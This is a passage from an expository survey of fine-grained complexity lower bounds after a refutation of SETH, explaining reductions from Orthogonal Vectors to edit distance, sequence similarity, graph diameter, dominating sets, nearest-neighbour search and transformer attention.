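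Each guess whose values add up to t becomes an OV instance. Every block of length s turns into 2^s new coordinates, one for each pattern of s bits. The first vector gets a 1 only at the pattern it contains. The second vector gets a 1 at every pattern whose inner product with its own block differs from the guess. The two new vectors therefore share a 1 in a block exactly when the guess is wrong there. For example, suppose the blocks are 10 and 11 and the guess is 1. With the patterns in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, the first block becomes 0010 and the second becomes 1001. These are orthogonal because the guess matches the inner product of 10 and 11, which is 1.

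The new vectors have (c/s)·2^s·log N coordinates, which is still a constant times log N, so the OV algorithm takes time N^(2−ε) on each guess. All the guesses together take time at most N^(2−ε/2). To find the largest inner product, one tries every value of t from d downwards.

For the distance problems, Chen and Williams use locality-sensitive hashing, which assigns points to buckets at random so that close points are more likely to land in the same bucket. They repeat this many times and record each point's buckets as a vector of zeros and ones, so that close points have a large inner product. Finding the closest pair approximately then reduces to finding the largest inner product approximately, which in turn reduces to OV.

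A similar equivalence holds for databases that must answer queries one at a time. In the partial match problem, a query specifies some bits and leaves the others open, and the database must return a stored string that matches the specified bits. Chen and Williams proved that partial match on n strings of length O(log n) has a data structure with polynomial space and query time n^(1−δ) if and only if approximate nearest-neighbour search has such a data structure for every constant approximation factor above 1, with the same δ throughout.

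The refutation of SETH does not affect these reductions, because they were proved without assuming it. They are also the best evidence left for the low-dimension hypothesis. People who work on geometry, databases and machine learning have long looked for faster ways to find similar items, and a truly subquadratic algorithm for approximate closest pairs would also have given one for OV. But this argument again relies on failed attempts.

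The equivalences do not carry over directly to moderate dimension. In the reduction above, s must grow with c, so the number of coordinates grows exponentially in c, and the reduction fails when c is itself a power of N. Using other methods, Chen and Williams showed that in moderate dimension OV is equivalent to approximating the smallest inner product. They also showed that finding the largest inner product, the smallest, and one equal to a given value are equivalent problems. Whether these two groups of problems are equivalent to each other is an open question.

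Jiawei Gao, Impagliazzo, Antonina Kolokolova and Williams had already shown that moderate-dimension OV is central to a much larger class, the first-order properties. These are statements about a graph or database written with "for all", "there exists" and the basic relations between its elements. In the language of sets, OV states that there exist sets A and B such that every element x is missing from A or from B, which takes three quantifiers. The statement that any two points of a graph have a common neighbour also takes three, and the statement that there exist k points that together neighbour all the others takes k + 1.

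On an input of m records, such as the edges of a graph, one can check a property with k + 1 quantifiers in about m^k steps. Gao and colleagues proved that if OV has a truly subquadratic algorithm in moderate dimension, then every such property with k ≥ 2 can be checked in m^(k−ε) steps for some ε > 0. Since OV is one of these properties, it is complete for the class, as SAT is for NP. A proof that even one of them needs m^(k−o(1)) steps would therefore establish the moderate-dimension hypothesis without any assumption about satisfiability.

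## What is left of the quadratic lower bound for edit distance?

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Biologists use it to align DNA sequences, and spelling checkers use it to guess the intended word. The quadratic lower bound on the time needed to compute it was the most famous consequence of SETH. The refutation damaged this bound less than one might expect, because the original proof did not need clauses of bounded width, and a later proof starts from satisfiability problems far harder than k-SAT.

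### The textbook algorithm

The standard algorithm fills in a table. Let D(i, j) be the edit distance between the first i symbols of one string and the first j symbols of the other. There are three ways to deal with the ends of these two pieces: delete the last symbol of the first, insert the last symbol of the second, or pair the two last symbols with each other. Pairing is free if the symbols are equal and costs 1 otherwise. Therefore

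D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c },

where c is 0 if the two symbols are equal and 1 if they differ. For "east" and "seat" the table is:

| | – | s | e | a | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| e | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| s | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| t | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The 1 in row a and column a is the distance between "ea" and "sea". The answer, 2, is in the bottom right corner. The two edits are deleting the first letter of "seat" and inserting an s before the t.

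Two strings of length L give a table of about L² entries, and each entry takes a constant number of steps. This is too slow for very long strings. *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time* (Backurs and Indyk, 2014) cites an estimate that aligning the human and mouse genomes this way would take about 95 years.

In 1980 William Masek and Michael Paterson reduced the time to compute edit distance to O(L²/log² L) for alphabets of constant size, and as of December 2026 nobody has done better in the worst case. *Edit Distance Approximation* (Gorbachev, 2026) confirms that there is still no truly subquadratic algorithm. An algorithm by Gad Landau and Uzi Vishkin finds a distance of k in O(L + k²) steps, so the quadratic bound concerns strings that differ a lot.

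### From vectors to strings

Backurs and Indyk reduce Orthogonal Vectors (OV) to edit distance. Their strings use the seven symbols 0 to 6, of which 0 and 1 carry the information and the rest serve as padding. Every coordinate of a vector becomes a block of four symbols:

| Coordinate | Block for a vector in the first list | Block for a vector in the second list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0111 | 0011 |
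| 1 | 0001 | 1111 |

The blocks differ in three places if both coordinates are 1, and in one place otherwise. Long runs of the symbol 2 around each block keep the blocks aligned, because shifting them would add more edits than it could save. Concatenating the blocks of two d-dimensional vectors a and b therefore gives strings at distance d + 2(a·b), where a·b is the number of coordinates in which both vectors are 1.

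This is not yet enough, because edit distance adds up the costs of all the pairs that an alignment matches. Suppose one alignment matches an orthogonal pair, at cost d, and a pair that shares ten 1s, at cost d + 20. Another alignment might match two pairs that share a single 1 each, at a total cost of 2d + 4. The second total is smaller even though it includes no orthogonal pair, so we could not tell from the distance whether such a pair exists. The construction works only if all non-orthogonal pairs cost the same.

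To achieve this, Backurs and Indyk give each vector in the first list a fallback. They first add a coordinate that is 0 in every vector of the first list and 1 in every vector of the second, which changes no inner product. The string for a then contains the blocks for a and also the blocks for the fixed vector (1, 0, …, 0), which has exactly one common 1 with every b. The layout is as follows:

- string for a: a run of 4s, the blocks of a, a run of 3s, the blocks of (1, 0, …, 0), a run of 4s
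- string for b: a run of 3s, the blocks of b, a run of 3s

If the blocks of b lie opposite those of a, the 3s after b match the 3s in the middle of the other string without any edits. The 3s before b replace a run of 4s, and the rest is deleted. If the blocks of b lie opposite the fallback blocks, the same happens in mirror image. Any alignment that mixes the two also requires edits in a third long run, so it costs more. Edit distance is the minimum over all alignments, so it equals C + 2·min(a·b, 1), where C depends only on d. Orthogonal pairs therefore have edit distance C, and all others have C + 2.

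The last step joins the strings for individual vectors into two long strings. The first contains the N strings of the first list, separated by very long runs of 5s. The second contains the N strings of the second list, separated in the same way, with N − 1 extra copies of the string for the all-ones vector on either side. With N = 3, the second string has seven pieces, with the three vectors of the second list in the middle and two all-ones pieces on each side. The three pieces of the first string can slide along these seven, so any vector of the first list can lie opposite any vector of the second while its neighbours still have partners. Runs of 6s at both ends of the first string align with the pieces of the second that extend past the others. The edit distance is a number Y, calculable in advance, if no pair is orthogonal, and at most Y − 2 if some pair is.

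### How long are the strings?

Runs of the symbol 5 make up most of each string. Each vector needs on the order of d³ copies of this symbol, so the strings have length O(N·d³). The hidden constant is huge (a vector with 10 coordinates becomes about 6 trillion symbols), but it does not affect the theorem. An edit distance algorithm that runs in time L^1.9 on strings of length L would solve OV in time O(N^1.9·d^5.7).

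The reduction's overhead is only a power of d, so the vectors need not be short, and the moderate-dimension OV hypothesis is enough. That hypothesis follows from the CNF-SAT hypothesis. A formula with n variables and n² clauses of any width becomes two strings of length about 2^(n/2)·n^6. The L^1.9 algorithm would then decide satisfiability in time 2^(0.95n)·n^11.4, which the 2026 algorithms cannot do.

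Backurs and Indyk stated their result in this form. They proved that a truly subquadratic algorithm for edit distance would decide satisfiability for CNF formulas with n variables and M clauses in time M^(O(1))·2^((1−ε)n), for some ε above 0. The theorem does not limit clause width, and nobody has found such a SAT algorithm. The full title of their paper ends with "unless SETH is false", and that condition is now met, but the refutation does not provide the SAT algorithm described in the theorem.

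Karl Bringmann and Marvin Künnemann later found a more compact construction that uses only the symbols 0 and 1. Zhou gives its length as O(N·d).

### Other ways of comparing sequences

Researchers proved quadratic lower bounds for several related problems at about the same time, and most of what holds for edit distance also holds for them. Two 2015 papers, one by Amir Abboud, Backurs and Virginia Vassilevska Williams and one by Bringmann and Künnemann, cover longest common subsequence (LCS) and dynamic time warping.

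LCS is the problem of finding the longest string that can be obtained from both inputs by deleting symbols. It is equivalent to edit distance with a substitution weight of 2, since a substitution then counts as much as a deletion and an insertion. Bringmann and Künnemann's construction works for any substitution weight above 0 and up to 2, so it covers both problems.

Dynamic time warping compares series of measurements, such as two recordings of the same word at different speeds. It repeats entries where edit distance would delete them and adds up the differences between paired entries. The lower bound holds even if the only values are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Zhou notes that for LCS and dynamic time warping, too, the strings grow only polynomially with the dimension, so moderate dimension suffices.

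The Fréchet distance between two curves is the length of the shortest leash that lets a person walk along one curve and a dog along the other, with neither going backwards. It is determined by the largest distance between them at any moment, whereas edit distance is a sum. A bad pair with a larger distance than its neighbours therefore cannot obscure a good pair, and no fallback is needed. Bringmann proved the quadratic bound for this problem in 2014, before the bound for edit distance was proved, and listed edit distance as an open problem.

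### Branching programs as strings

Backurs and Indyk's strings encode little more than a check that no coordinate is one in both of two vectors. In *Simulating Branching Programs with Edit Distance and Friends*, Abboud, Vassilevska Williams and colleagues (2015) showed that edit distance can encode much more complicated checks by reducing branching-program satisfiability to it. That problem is at least as hard as CNF-SAT and probably much harder.

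Their programs consist of T layers of W nodes each. Every layer except the last reads one input variable, and every edge to the next layer is labeled 0 or 1. For a given input, an edge is open if its label equals the value of the variable read. The program accepts the input if a path of open edges leads from a start node in the first layer to an accepting node in the last. The programs are nondeterministic, so several open edges may leave the same node. Testing whether an odd number of the n variables are true requires a very large CNF formula, but a program needs only n + 1 layers of two nodes each, one for an even count so far and one for an odd count.

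The reduction turns a program with n variables into two binary strings of length

2^(n/2) · T^(O(log W)),

in time proportional to that length. For a tight lower bound, the second factor must be 2^(o(n)). There are two useful ranges in which it is:

- The width is constant and the length is at most 2^(o(n)). By a theorem of David Barrington, a circuit of depth h with two-input gates becomes a program of width 5 and length 4^h, so this range includes all circuits of depth o(n). It also includes all Boolean formulas of size 2^(o(n)), because one can rebalance a formula of size s to depth O(log s).
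- The width and the length are both at most 2^(o(√n)). Programs of this size can express every nondeterministic computation that uses o(√n) bits of memory.

An edit distance algorithm with running time L^(2−ε) would decide satisfiability for all of these in time about 2^((1−ε/2)n).

The reduction splits the variables into halves, as before. An assignment a to the first half determines which edges are open in the layers that read those variables, and an assignment b to the second half determines which are open in the other layers. The aim is to build one string from a alone and another from b alone. The edit distance between them should be a fixed number if the open edges contain a path from the start node to the accepting node, and larger otherwise.

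The construction is recursive. For two nodes u and v in neighbouring layers, the first of which reads a variable from the first half, the string for a is 1 if the edge from u to v is open and 0 otherwise. The string for b is 1, so the two strings are equal exactly when the edge is open.

If u and v are 2^k layers apart, any path between them passes through one of the W nodes in the layer halfway. For each such node z, the reduction builds a block from the strings for "u to z" and "z to v", which come from the previous level of the recursion, and then concatenates the W blocks. Padding ensures that an optimal alignment matches only one block of the first string with one of the second, and that everything else adds a fixed amount to the cost. An optimal alignment therefore selects a z that lies on a path from u to v, if one exists. Savitch's theorem, a classical result on searching for paths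 with little memory, uses the same idea, and any algorithm for edit distance carries out the search implicitly.

The alignment might match the block for z in one string with the block for a different node z′ in the other. It would then combine open edges from two different routes and could indicate a path that does not exist. Each block therefore also contains a label for its midpoint, and matching different labels requires extra edits.

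Each level of the recursion lengthens the strings by a factor on the order of W², mostly because of padding. With log₂ T levels, the length is W^(O(log T)), or equivalently T^(O(log W)). The reduction then joins the strings for all 2^(n/2) assignments to each half of the variables, much as Backurs and Indyk do, again with a fallback that gives all unsuccessful pairs the same edit distance.

The proof works for any measure that supports the basic building blocks of Bringmann and Künnemann's framework, including longest common subsequence (LCS) and dynamic time warping. It also extends to the LCS of K strings. The textbook algorithm takes about L^K steps on K strings of length L, and the strings in the proof have length about 2^(n/K), so their lengths again multiply to about 2^n. The Fréchet distance does not fit the framework, but *Tighter Connections Between Formula-SAT and Shaving Logs*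 (Abboud and Bringmann, 2018) gives a separate reduction to it from Boolean formula satisfiability.

### Why the new algorithms do not help with branching programs

Translating a branching program into k-SAT adds variables for its nodes, and with n² nodes the 2026 algorithms are already slower than exhaustive search. The reduction to edit distance allows programs whose size grows much faster than any power of n.

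There is also a positive reason, though not a proof, to think the problem is hard. The reduction covers circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth, which can do most of linear algebra. Abboud and colleagues point out that cryptographers believe such circuits can also compute one-way functions, which are easy to evaluate and hard to invert. Finding an input that produces a given output is a satisfiability problem on the input bits. An algorithm that solved satisfiability for all such circuits in time 2^((1−δ)n) would therefore invert every one-way function of this type in that time, faster than exhaustive search. Nobody had comparable grounds for believing SETH, which concerned formulas with linearly many clauses.

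This evidence is limited because cryptographers do not depend on the exponent being exactly n. A function can be secure enough for cryptography even if some attack takes time 2^(n/2). A truly subquadratic algorithm for edit distance would therefore not contradict what cryptographers believe.

### Removing logarithmic factors

The bound of Backurs and Indyk excludes only savings by a fixed power of L, so it leaves room for an algorithm that takes time L²/log^100 L. Reductions from CNF-SAT can't exclude savings that small. The known algorithms for CNF-SAT already beat 2^n by more than any polynomial factor, so an edit distance algorithm would have to save a factor of more than about 2^(log L/log log L) to give a faster algorithm for CNF-SAT. Abboud and Bringmann proved that a fine-grained reduction that derived a bound such as L²/log^c L for LCS from SETH would itself have refuted SETH.

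Branching programs make finer statements possible, because for large formulas researchers do not know how to beat exhaustive search even slightly. The length L of the strings is about 2^(n/2), so log L is proportional to n, and dividing the time for edit distance by log^c L divides the time for satisfiability by about n^c. If c is large enough, this outweighs the polynomial overhead of the reduction. Abboud and colleagues combined this with Williams's method of turning faster satisfiability algorithms into circuit lower bounds, and obtained three results:

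- Suppose edit distance or LCS has a truly subquadratic algorithm. Then some problem in E^NP has no formulas of size 2^(o(n)) and no circuits of depth o(n). (E^NP is the class of problems solvable in time 2^(O(n)) with a subroutine that answers NP questions in a single step.)
- Suppose either problem has an algorithm with running time O(L²/log^c L) for every constant c. Then some problem solvable in nondeterministic time 2^(O(n)) has no circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth.
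- Suppose LCS has an algorithm with running time O(L²/log^1000 L). Then some problem in E^NP has no formulas of size O(n^5). For edit distance, too, an exponent of roughly 1000 gives new lower bounds.

An exponent of 1000 is far above the 2 that Masek and Paterson achieved. Abboud and Bringmann closed most of the gap for LCS with a reduction that turns a formula of size s into strings of length 2^(n/2)·s^(1+o(1)). An LCS algorithm that runs in time L²/log^c L on strings of length L then takes about 2^n·s²/n^c steps, and simulating its arithmetic on a machine with shorter words adds another factor of about n. For s = n³, the total is 2^n·n^(7−c), up to small factors. Any c above 7 would therefore beat exhaustive search on formulas of slightly more than cubic size, which no known algorithm did. If c is above 17, the saving exceeds n^10, which is enough for Williams's method to prove that E^NP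 has no formulas of cubic size.

Abboud and Bringmann started from cubic formulas because algorithms for smaller ones already existed, and because the best lower bound for formula size, which Johan Håstad proved in 1993, was also about n³. The same thresholds of 7 and 17 apply to the Fréchet distance and to matching regular expressions. For LCS, they require an alphabet that grows, however slowly, with the length of the strings. Abboud and Bringmann did not extend these thresholds to edit distance, where the threshold remains near 1000. An L²/log³ L algorithm for edit distance would be the first such improvement in 46 years, but it would not by itself prove anything new about circuits.

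None of these implications depends on SETH or any other hypothesis, so the refutation doesn't affect them. They suggest that a faster algorithm would be hard to find, but they don't rule one out. Chukhin wrote in November 2026 that nobody has proved even a superlinear lower bound on the circuit size of a problem in NP.

### What one may now claim

A truly subquadratic algorithm for edit distance would refute two open hypotheses, so the quadratic lower bound holds if either is true. One is the moderate-dimension OV hypothesis. The other is that satisfiability for branching programs of size up to 2^(o(√n)) needs time 2^(n−o(n)).

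The same problem underlies both. The task is to decide, given two lists of N vectors and a branching program, whether the program accepts some pair with one vector from each list. If the lists contain all assignments to the two halves of the variables, this is satisfiability for branching programs. OV is the special case where the program reads the two vectors' coordinates alternately and gets stuck if it finds a 1 in both. Such a program has width 2 and 2d + 1 layers. The reduction of Abboud and colleagues works for arbitrary lists, so edit distance is at least as hard as the general problem, for which even a small improvement on comparing all pairs would be a new result.

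This gives the bound for edit distance a better foundation than the bound for OV has. A truly subquadratic algorithm for OV in moderate dimension would refute the CNF-SAT hypothesis and remove the basis for Backurs and Indyk's proof. But the branching-program hypothesis could still be true, and if it were, edit distance would still need quadratic time.

The lower bound is not known to follow from the weakest satisfiability hypothesis, which concerns circuits of polynomial size and any depth. The reduction handles only depth o(n). A circuit with n² gates may have depth n², and nobody knows how to encode it in strings of length 2^(n/2+o(n)). The lower bound also covers randomized algorithms only if the hypothesis does. Zhou assumes only that deterministic algorithms cannot solve a certain family of formulas quickly, and therefore rules out only fast deterministic algorithms for edit distance.

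Authors have begun to describe the lower bound differently. Gorbachev credits Backurs and Indyk with a lower bound under the OV hypothesis, without mentioning SETH, and adds that the hypothesis "still stands".

### Approximation

The lower bound never applied to approximation algorithms. In Backurs and Indyk's construction, an orthogonal pair lowers the edit distance by 2, while the total distance is more than a billion times N. An algorithm with a one per cent error could not detect this difference, and Backurs and Indyk said in their paper that the argument does not extend to approximation.

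In 2018 Diptarka Chakraborty and colleagues found the first truly subquadratic algorithm that approximates edit distance to within a constant factor. It ran in time L^(12/7) with a factor of 1680, which others soon reduced to just above 3. For every δ above 0, *Edit Distance in Near Linear Time* (Andoni and Nosatzki, 2020) achieved some constant factor in time L^(1+δ). *Approximation Schemes for Edit Distance and LCS in Quasi-Strongly Subquadratic Time* (Mao and Rubinstein, 2026) achieved a factor of 1 + ε, for any fixed ε above 0, in time smaller than L² by a factor that exceeds every power of log L. An exact algorithm with the same saving would prove the circuit lower bounds described above.

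On October 6, 2026, three weeks before announcing the refutation of ETH, OpenAI published a randomized algorithm that approximates edit distance to within a factor of 1 + ε in time L^(1+o(1)). The smallest factor previously achieved in truly subquadratic time was 3, by an algorithm that Gorbachev had posted four days earlier, with running time about L^(11/6). An almost linear algorithm can therefore find the distance to within one per cent, but no known algorithm finds it exactly in time L^1.99.

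When edits have different weights, however, even approximation can be hard. Biologists comparing proteins often use weights that depend on which amino acid replaces which, and these need not behave like distances. Gorbachev proved that, under the OV hypothesis, no truly subquadratic algorithm approximates edit distance with arbitrary weights within any constant factor. This holds even with three symbols if replacing x by y has the same weight as replacing y by x. Without that symmetry, it holds with two symbols, even if a detour through a third string never lowers the total weight. If the alphabet grows in proportion to the strings, an algorithm must look up on the order of L² weights, and this bound doesn't depend on any hypothesis. For weights that satisfy both conditions, Gorbachev's algorithm comes within a factor of 3 in time about L^(40/21).

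## What is left of the bounds for graph distances, similarity search and attention?

The lower bound for edit distance still has support because the reduction behind it also works for long vectors. SETH also implied lower bounds for two graph problems, measuring the largest distance in a sparse network and finding k vertices that together neighbour all the others. Those reductions work for vectors with N^δ coordinates, or for formulas with polynomially many clauses, so the CNF-SAT hypothesis still implies both bounds. SETH's bounds for approximate similarity search and the attention computation in language models are usually stated for vectors with about log N coordinates, and in that form only the low-dimension OV hypothesis still implies them.

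| Problem | Bound that SETH implied | What the reduction tolerates | Assumption that supports it now | Faster since October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling diameter 2 from 3 with m edges | No O(m^(2−ε)) algorithm | N^δ coordinates | OV in moderate dimension | Only on dense graphs |
| k-Dominating Set on n vertices, k ≥ 3 | No O(n^(k−ε)) algorithm | Polynomially many clauses of any width | CNF-SAT hypothesis | No |
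| Closest pair of n points within a factor 1 + ε | No O(n^(2−δ)) algorithm if ε is small enough | Order log N coordinates | OV in low dimension | No |
| Attention on n tokens with order log n coordinates | No O(n^(2−ε)) algorithm if entries reach order √(log n) | Order log N coordinates | OV in low dimension | Only for a fixed number of coordinates |

### Diameter

The diameter of a graph is the largest distance between two of its vertices, counted in edges. Searching outwards from every vertex finds it in about mn steps on a graph with n vertices and m edges. This is quadratic on a sparse graph, where m is not much larger than n. In 2013 Liam Roditty and Virginia Vassilevska Williams proved that, under SETH, no algorithm can tell diameter 2 from diameter 3 in time O(m^(2−ε)), so none this fast can approximate the diameter within a factor below 3/2. A factor of roughly 3/2 is possible in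 truly subquadratic time.

The reduction turns two lists of vectors into a graph. Every vector and every coordinate becomes a vertex, and an edge joins a vector to each coordinate in which it has a 1. Two more vertices, x and y, provide short cuts. The vertex x neighbours all vectors of the first list and all coordinates, y neighbours all vectors of the second list and all coordinates, and an edge joins x to y. Suppose that the first list contains 110 and 011, the second contains 100 and 011, and the coordinates are c1, c2 and c3. The neighbours of the vectors are then:

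- 110 in the first list: c1, c2, x
- 011 in the first list: c2, c3, x
- 100 in the second list: c1, y
- 011 in the second list: c2, c3, y

Two vectors from different lists are at distance 2 exactly when both have a 1 in the same coordinate. The vectors 011 and 100 are orthogonal, so they have no common neighbour, and the shortest route between them has three edges, for example through x and y. All other pairs of vertices are at most two edges apart, because of a shared coordinate or one of the short cuts, so the diameter is 3. Changing 100 to 110 would add an edge from that vector to c2, which would remove the only orthogonal pair and lower the diameter to 2.

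Two lists of N vectors in d dimensions give a graph with at most 2Nd + 2N + 2d + 1 edges. An algorithm that distinguished diameter 2 from diameter 3 in m^1.9 steps, where m is the number of edges, would solve OV in time N^1.9 times a polynomial in d. The moderate-dimension hypothesis rules this out, and therefore so does the CNF-SAT hypothesis. Several later papers on approximating the diameter stated SETH for formulas with O(n) clauses, the case that has become easy. The lower bound for distinguishing 2 from 3 can instead assume hardness for formulas with more clauses.

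*A Note on Hardness of Diameter Approximation* (2017) already relied on the OV hypothesis with a factor polynomial in d, and extended the bound beyond graphs with very small diameters. By stretching the graph, it showed that distinguishing diameter 2ℓ + q from 3ℓ + q is also hard, for example 200 from 300.

*Improved Quantum Query Bounds for Boolean Matrix Product Verification* (2026) also uses a reduction in the other direction. It gives each vertex of a graph a vector with a 1 for the vertex itself and for each neighbour. Two vertices are at most two steps apart exactly when their vectors share a 1, so the diameter is at most 2 exactly when no two vectors are orthogonal. In a sparse graph these vectors have n coordinates but few ones. The theorem of Gao and colleagues on first-order properties covers this case. It implies that if OV in moderate dimension has a truly subquadratic algorithm,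 so does deciding whether a sparse graph has diameter at most 2. The quadratic bound for telling 2 from 3 therefore holds if the moderate-dimension OV hypothesis does, and the bound for deciding whether the diameter is at most 2 is equivalent to that hypothesis.

Diameter problems on dense graphs can now be solved faster. Squaring the adjacency matrix, the table that records which vertices are neighbours, shows which pairs have a common neighbour. According to Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks records for classic problems, an OpenAI paper of October 2 lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication from about 2.371 to 2.25, so deciding whether a dense graph has diameter at most 2 now takes about n^2.25 steps. When edges have lengths, the all-pairs shortest paths algorithm of Alman and Vassilevska Williams finds the largest distance in O(n^2.9995) steps, the first improvement on n³ by a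 fixed power of n. Neither algorithm helps on sparse graphs, where searching from every vertex takes only about n² steps.

### k-Dominating Set

A dominating set in a graph is a set of vertices that together neighbour all the others. For each fixed k ≥ 7, an algorithm using fast matrix multiplication can decide in time n^(k+o(1)) whether an n-vertex graph has a dominating set of k vertices. Mihai Pătraşcu and Ryan Williams proved in 2010 that solving this problem in O(n^(k−ε)) time, for any k ≥ 3 and ε > 0, would refute SETH.

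Their reduction starts directly from CNF-SAT. It divides the n variables into k equal groups and creates a vertex for each of the 2^(n/k) assignments to each group. Assignments to the same group are all adjacent to one another, and each group also has a guard, a vertex adjacent only to the assignments to that group. Each clause becomes a vertex adjacent to the assignments that make it true. Because of the guards, any dominating set of k vertices must contain exactly one vertex from each group, counting the guard as part of the group. If that vertex is the guard, any assignment to the group can replace it. The k chosen assignments then dominate all the clause vertices exactly when together they satisfy the formula.

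For example, the formula (x or y or not z) and (not x or z) has three variables, so with k = 3 each group has one variable. The graph has six assignment vertices, three guards and two clause vertices. Setting all three variables to true gives a dominating set, because the vertex for x = 1 neighbours the first clause vertex and the vertex for z = 1 neighbours the second. If z is set to false instead, none of the chosen vertices neighbours the second clause vertex.

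With 60 variables and k = 3, the assignments give about 3.1 million vertices, and there are 2^60 ways to choose one from each group, the same as the number of full assignments. Each clause adds one vertex, whatever its length, though longer clauses have more neighbours. The number of clauses could grow to about 2^(n/k) without noticeably affecting the running time, so the CNF-SAT hypothesis is enough.

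The same graph works for k-OV, the version of OV with k lists, if vectors replace the assignments and coordinates replace the clauses. As Chukhin reports, Fischer, Künnemann and Redzic observed in 2024 that a fast algorithm for k-Dominating Set would refute the k-OV conjecture, under which k-OV needs time close to N^k. The reduction works even with a polynomial number of coordinates. Basing the bound on k-OV makes it independent of formulas, but the k-OV conjecture is at least as strong an assumption as the one behind the diameter bound. A truly subquadratic algorithm for ordinary OV in moderate dimension would also solve k-OV faster, since one could merge the k lists into two.

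Chukhin also proved a lower bound for constant-depth circuits that needs no hypothesis. In these circuits, an AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs, but every path from an input to the output passes through a bounded number of gates. For every k ≥ 2 and δ > 0, such a circuit needs at least n^(k−δ) gates to decide whether a large enough graph with n vertices has a dominating set of size k. Exhaustive search can be written as such a circuit, so it is nearly optimal within the model. But the model is weak, because its circuits need exponentially many gates to tell whether an odd number of their inputs are true. They cannot carry out the kind of algebra that refuted ETH, so the theorem implies little about algorithms in general.

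The October results have not led to a faster algorithm for k-Dominating Set. Better matrix multiplication could at most bring the running time for small k closer to n^k, because the known method computes a separate matrix entry for each choice of k vertices.

### Closest pairs and nearest neighbours

Search engines and recommendation systems look for items that resemble a given one, and an approximate answer is usually good enough. In 2017 Amir Abboud, Aviad Rubinstein and Ryan Williams showed that, under SETH, no truly subquadratic algorithm can approximate the largest inner product between two lists of vectors to within a constant factor. Rubinstein extended this to distances in 2018. Under SETH, for every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that finding the closest pair between two sets of n points, to within a factor of 1 + ε, takes at least n^(2−δ) time. The bound holds for Euclidean distance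 and several others. It also implies that, even after any polynomial amount of preprocessing, a database needs about n^(1−δ) steps for each approximate nearest-neighbour query.

In OV, a non-orthogonal pair can differ from an orthogonal one by a single shared 1 among d coordinates. An approximation algorithm would miss so small a difference, so the reduction has to enlarge it. Abboud, Rubinstein and Williams did this with polynomials, in a way similar to checking a long calculation at a random point.

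We arrange the d coordinates in T rows of length ℓ = d/T and calculate modulo a prime q. For a vector a, let A_i be the polynomial of degree below ℓ whose values at 1, …, ℓ are the entries of row i, and define B_i the same way for b. The polynomial P = A_1·B_1 + … + A_T·B_T has degree at most 2ℓ − 2, and its value at j is the number of shared ones in column j. If q is larger than T, the vectors are orthogonal exactly when P(j) = 0 for every j from 1 to ℓ.

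The reduction now guesses P by trying every polynomial G of degree at most 2ℓ − 2 that is 0 at these points. For each guess, it builds new vectors from a and b separately. For every r modulo q, the new vector for a has a 1 at the combination of values A_1(r), …, A_T(r), and the new vector for b has a 1 at every combination that would give P(r) = G(r). The inner product of the new vectors is therefore the number of points r at which P and G agree. If a and b are orthogonal, the inner product is q for the guess G = P. If they are not, no guess equals P, so the inner product is always at most 2ℓ − 2, because two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than 2ℓ − 2 points. When q is above 4ℓ, 2ℓ − 2 is less than half of q, so a rough approximation of the inner product is enough to distinguish the two cases.

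This enlargement is possible only if the original vectors are short. There are about q^ℓ guesses, and the new vectors have q^(T+1) coordinates. For d = c log N, one can choose T to give at most N^ε guesses and N^(o(1)) coordinates. Rubinstein replaced the polynomials with codes from algebraic geometry, which allows q and T to be constants and makes the gap a fixed fraction of the vectors' length. For d = log² N, keeping the number of guesses below N^ε requires T to be larger than log N. The new vectors then have more than N coordinates, so writing them down takes more than quadratic time. Zhou's formulas, which give vectors of about this length, therefore cannot restore the bound, and neither can the CNF-SAT hypothesis.

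A result in *Finding the Farthest in High Dimensions* (2026), which uses a lemma of Abboud and Ron-Zewi, shows how quickly the gap closes. If OV with C log N coordinates needs time N^(2−η), then it is hard to approximate the largest inner product to within about (η/C)² times the dimension, up to logarithmic factors. Making C ten times as large reduces this error by a factor of about a hundred.

A weaker lower bound remains for nearly exact answers. The same paper encodes OV vectors with D coordinates as points, so that estimating the largest distance between the points with relative error 1/(8D) reveals whether there is an orthogonal pair. The paper sets D = C log N. With D = N^δ instead, the argument would need only the moderate-dimension hypothesis, but it would rule out only algorithms whose error shrinks like a power of N, and people who search for similar images do not need that much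 accuracy.

Approximate closest pair is one of the problems that Chen and Williams showed to be equivalent to low-dimension OV, so the bound is exactly as credible as the low-dimension OV hypothesis. Nobody has found a truly subquadratic algorithm for either problem.

### Attention

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, repeatedly lets each token of a text draw on all the others. For each token it computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. The output for query q is a weighted average of the values, where the value for key k has weight proportional to e^(q·k). With n tokens, this takes n² query-key comparisons. The widely used program FlashAttention manages memory better but still makes all n² comparisons.

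Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde proved in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) that, assuming SETH, several variants of attention require quadratic time, even to compute approximately. They also showed that linear time is possible if a polynomial replaces the exponential function.

A short construction reduces OV to attention. It multiplies each vector a of the first list by √(2 ln N) to get a query, and each vector b of the second list by −√(2 ln N) to get a key with value 1, then adds an all-zero key with value 0. Before normalization, the weight of b for the query from a is N^(−2(a·b)), which is 1 if the two vectors are orthogonal and at most 1/N² otherwise. The extra key always has weight 1, so the output for a is at least 1/2 if some b is orthogonal to a, and at most 1/N otherwise.

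This construction works for vectors of any length, so attention with n^δ coordinates needs quadratic time under the moderate-dimension hypothesis. The CNF-SAT hypothesis supports somewhat shorter vectors too, because a formula with n^c clauses gives a number of coordinates proportional to (log N)^c. Actual transformers use far fewer coordinates, typically 64 or 128 in each attention computation. For comparison, log₂ of a million tokens is about 20. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) states that the bound of Duman Keles and colleagues applies to any dimension that grows faster than log n. For dimensions just above log n, only the low-dimension OV hypothesis implies this bound.

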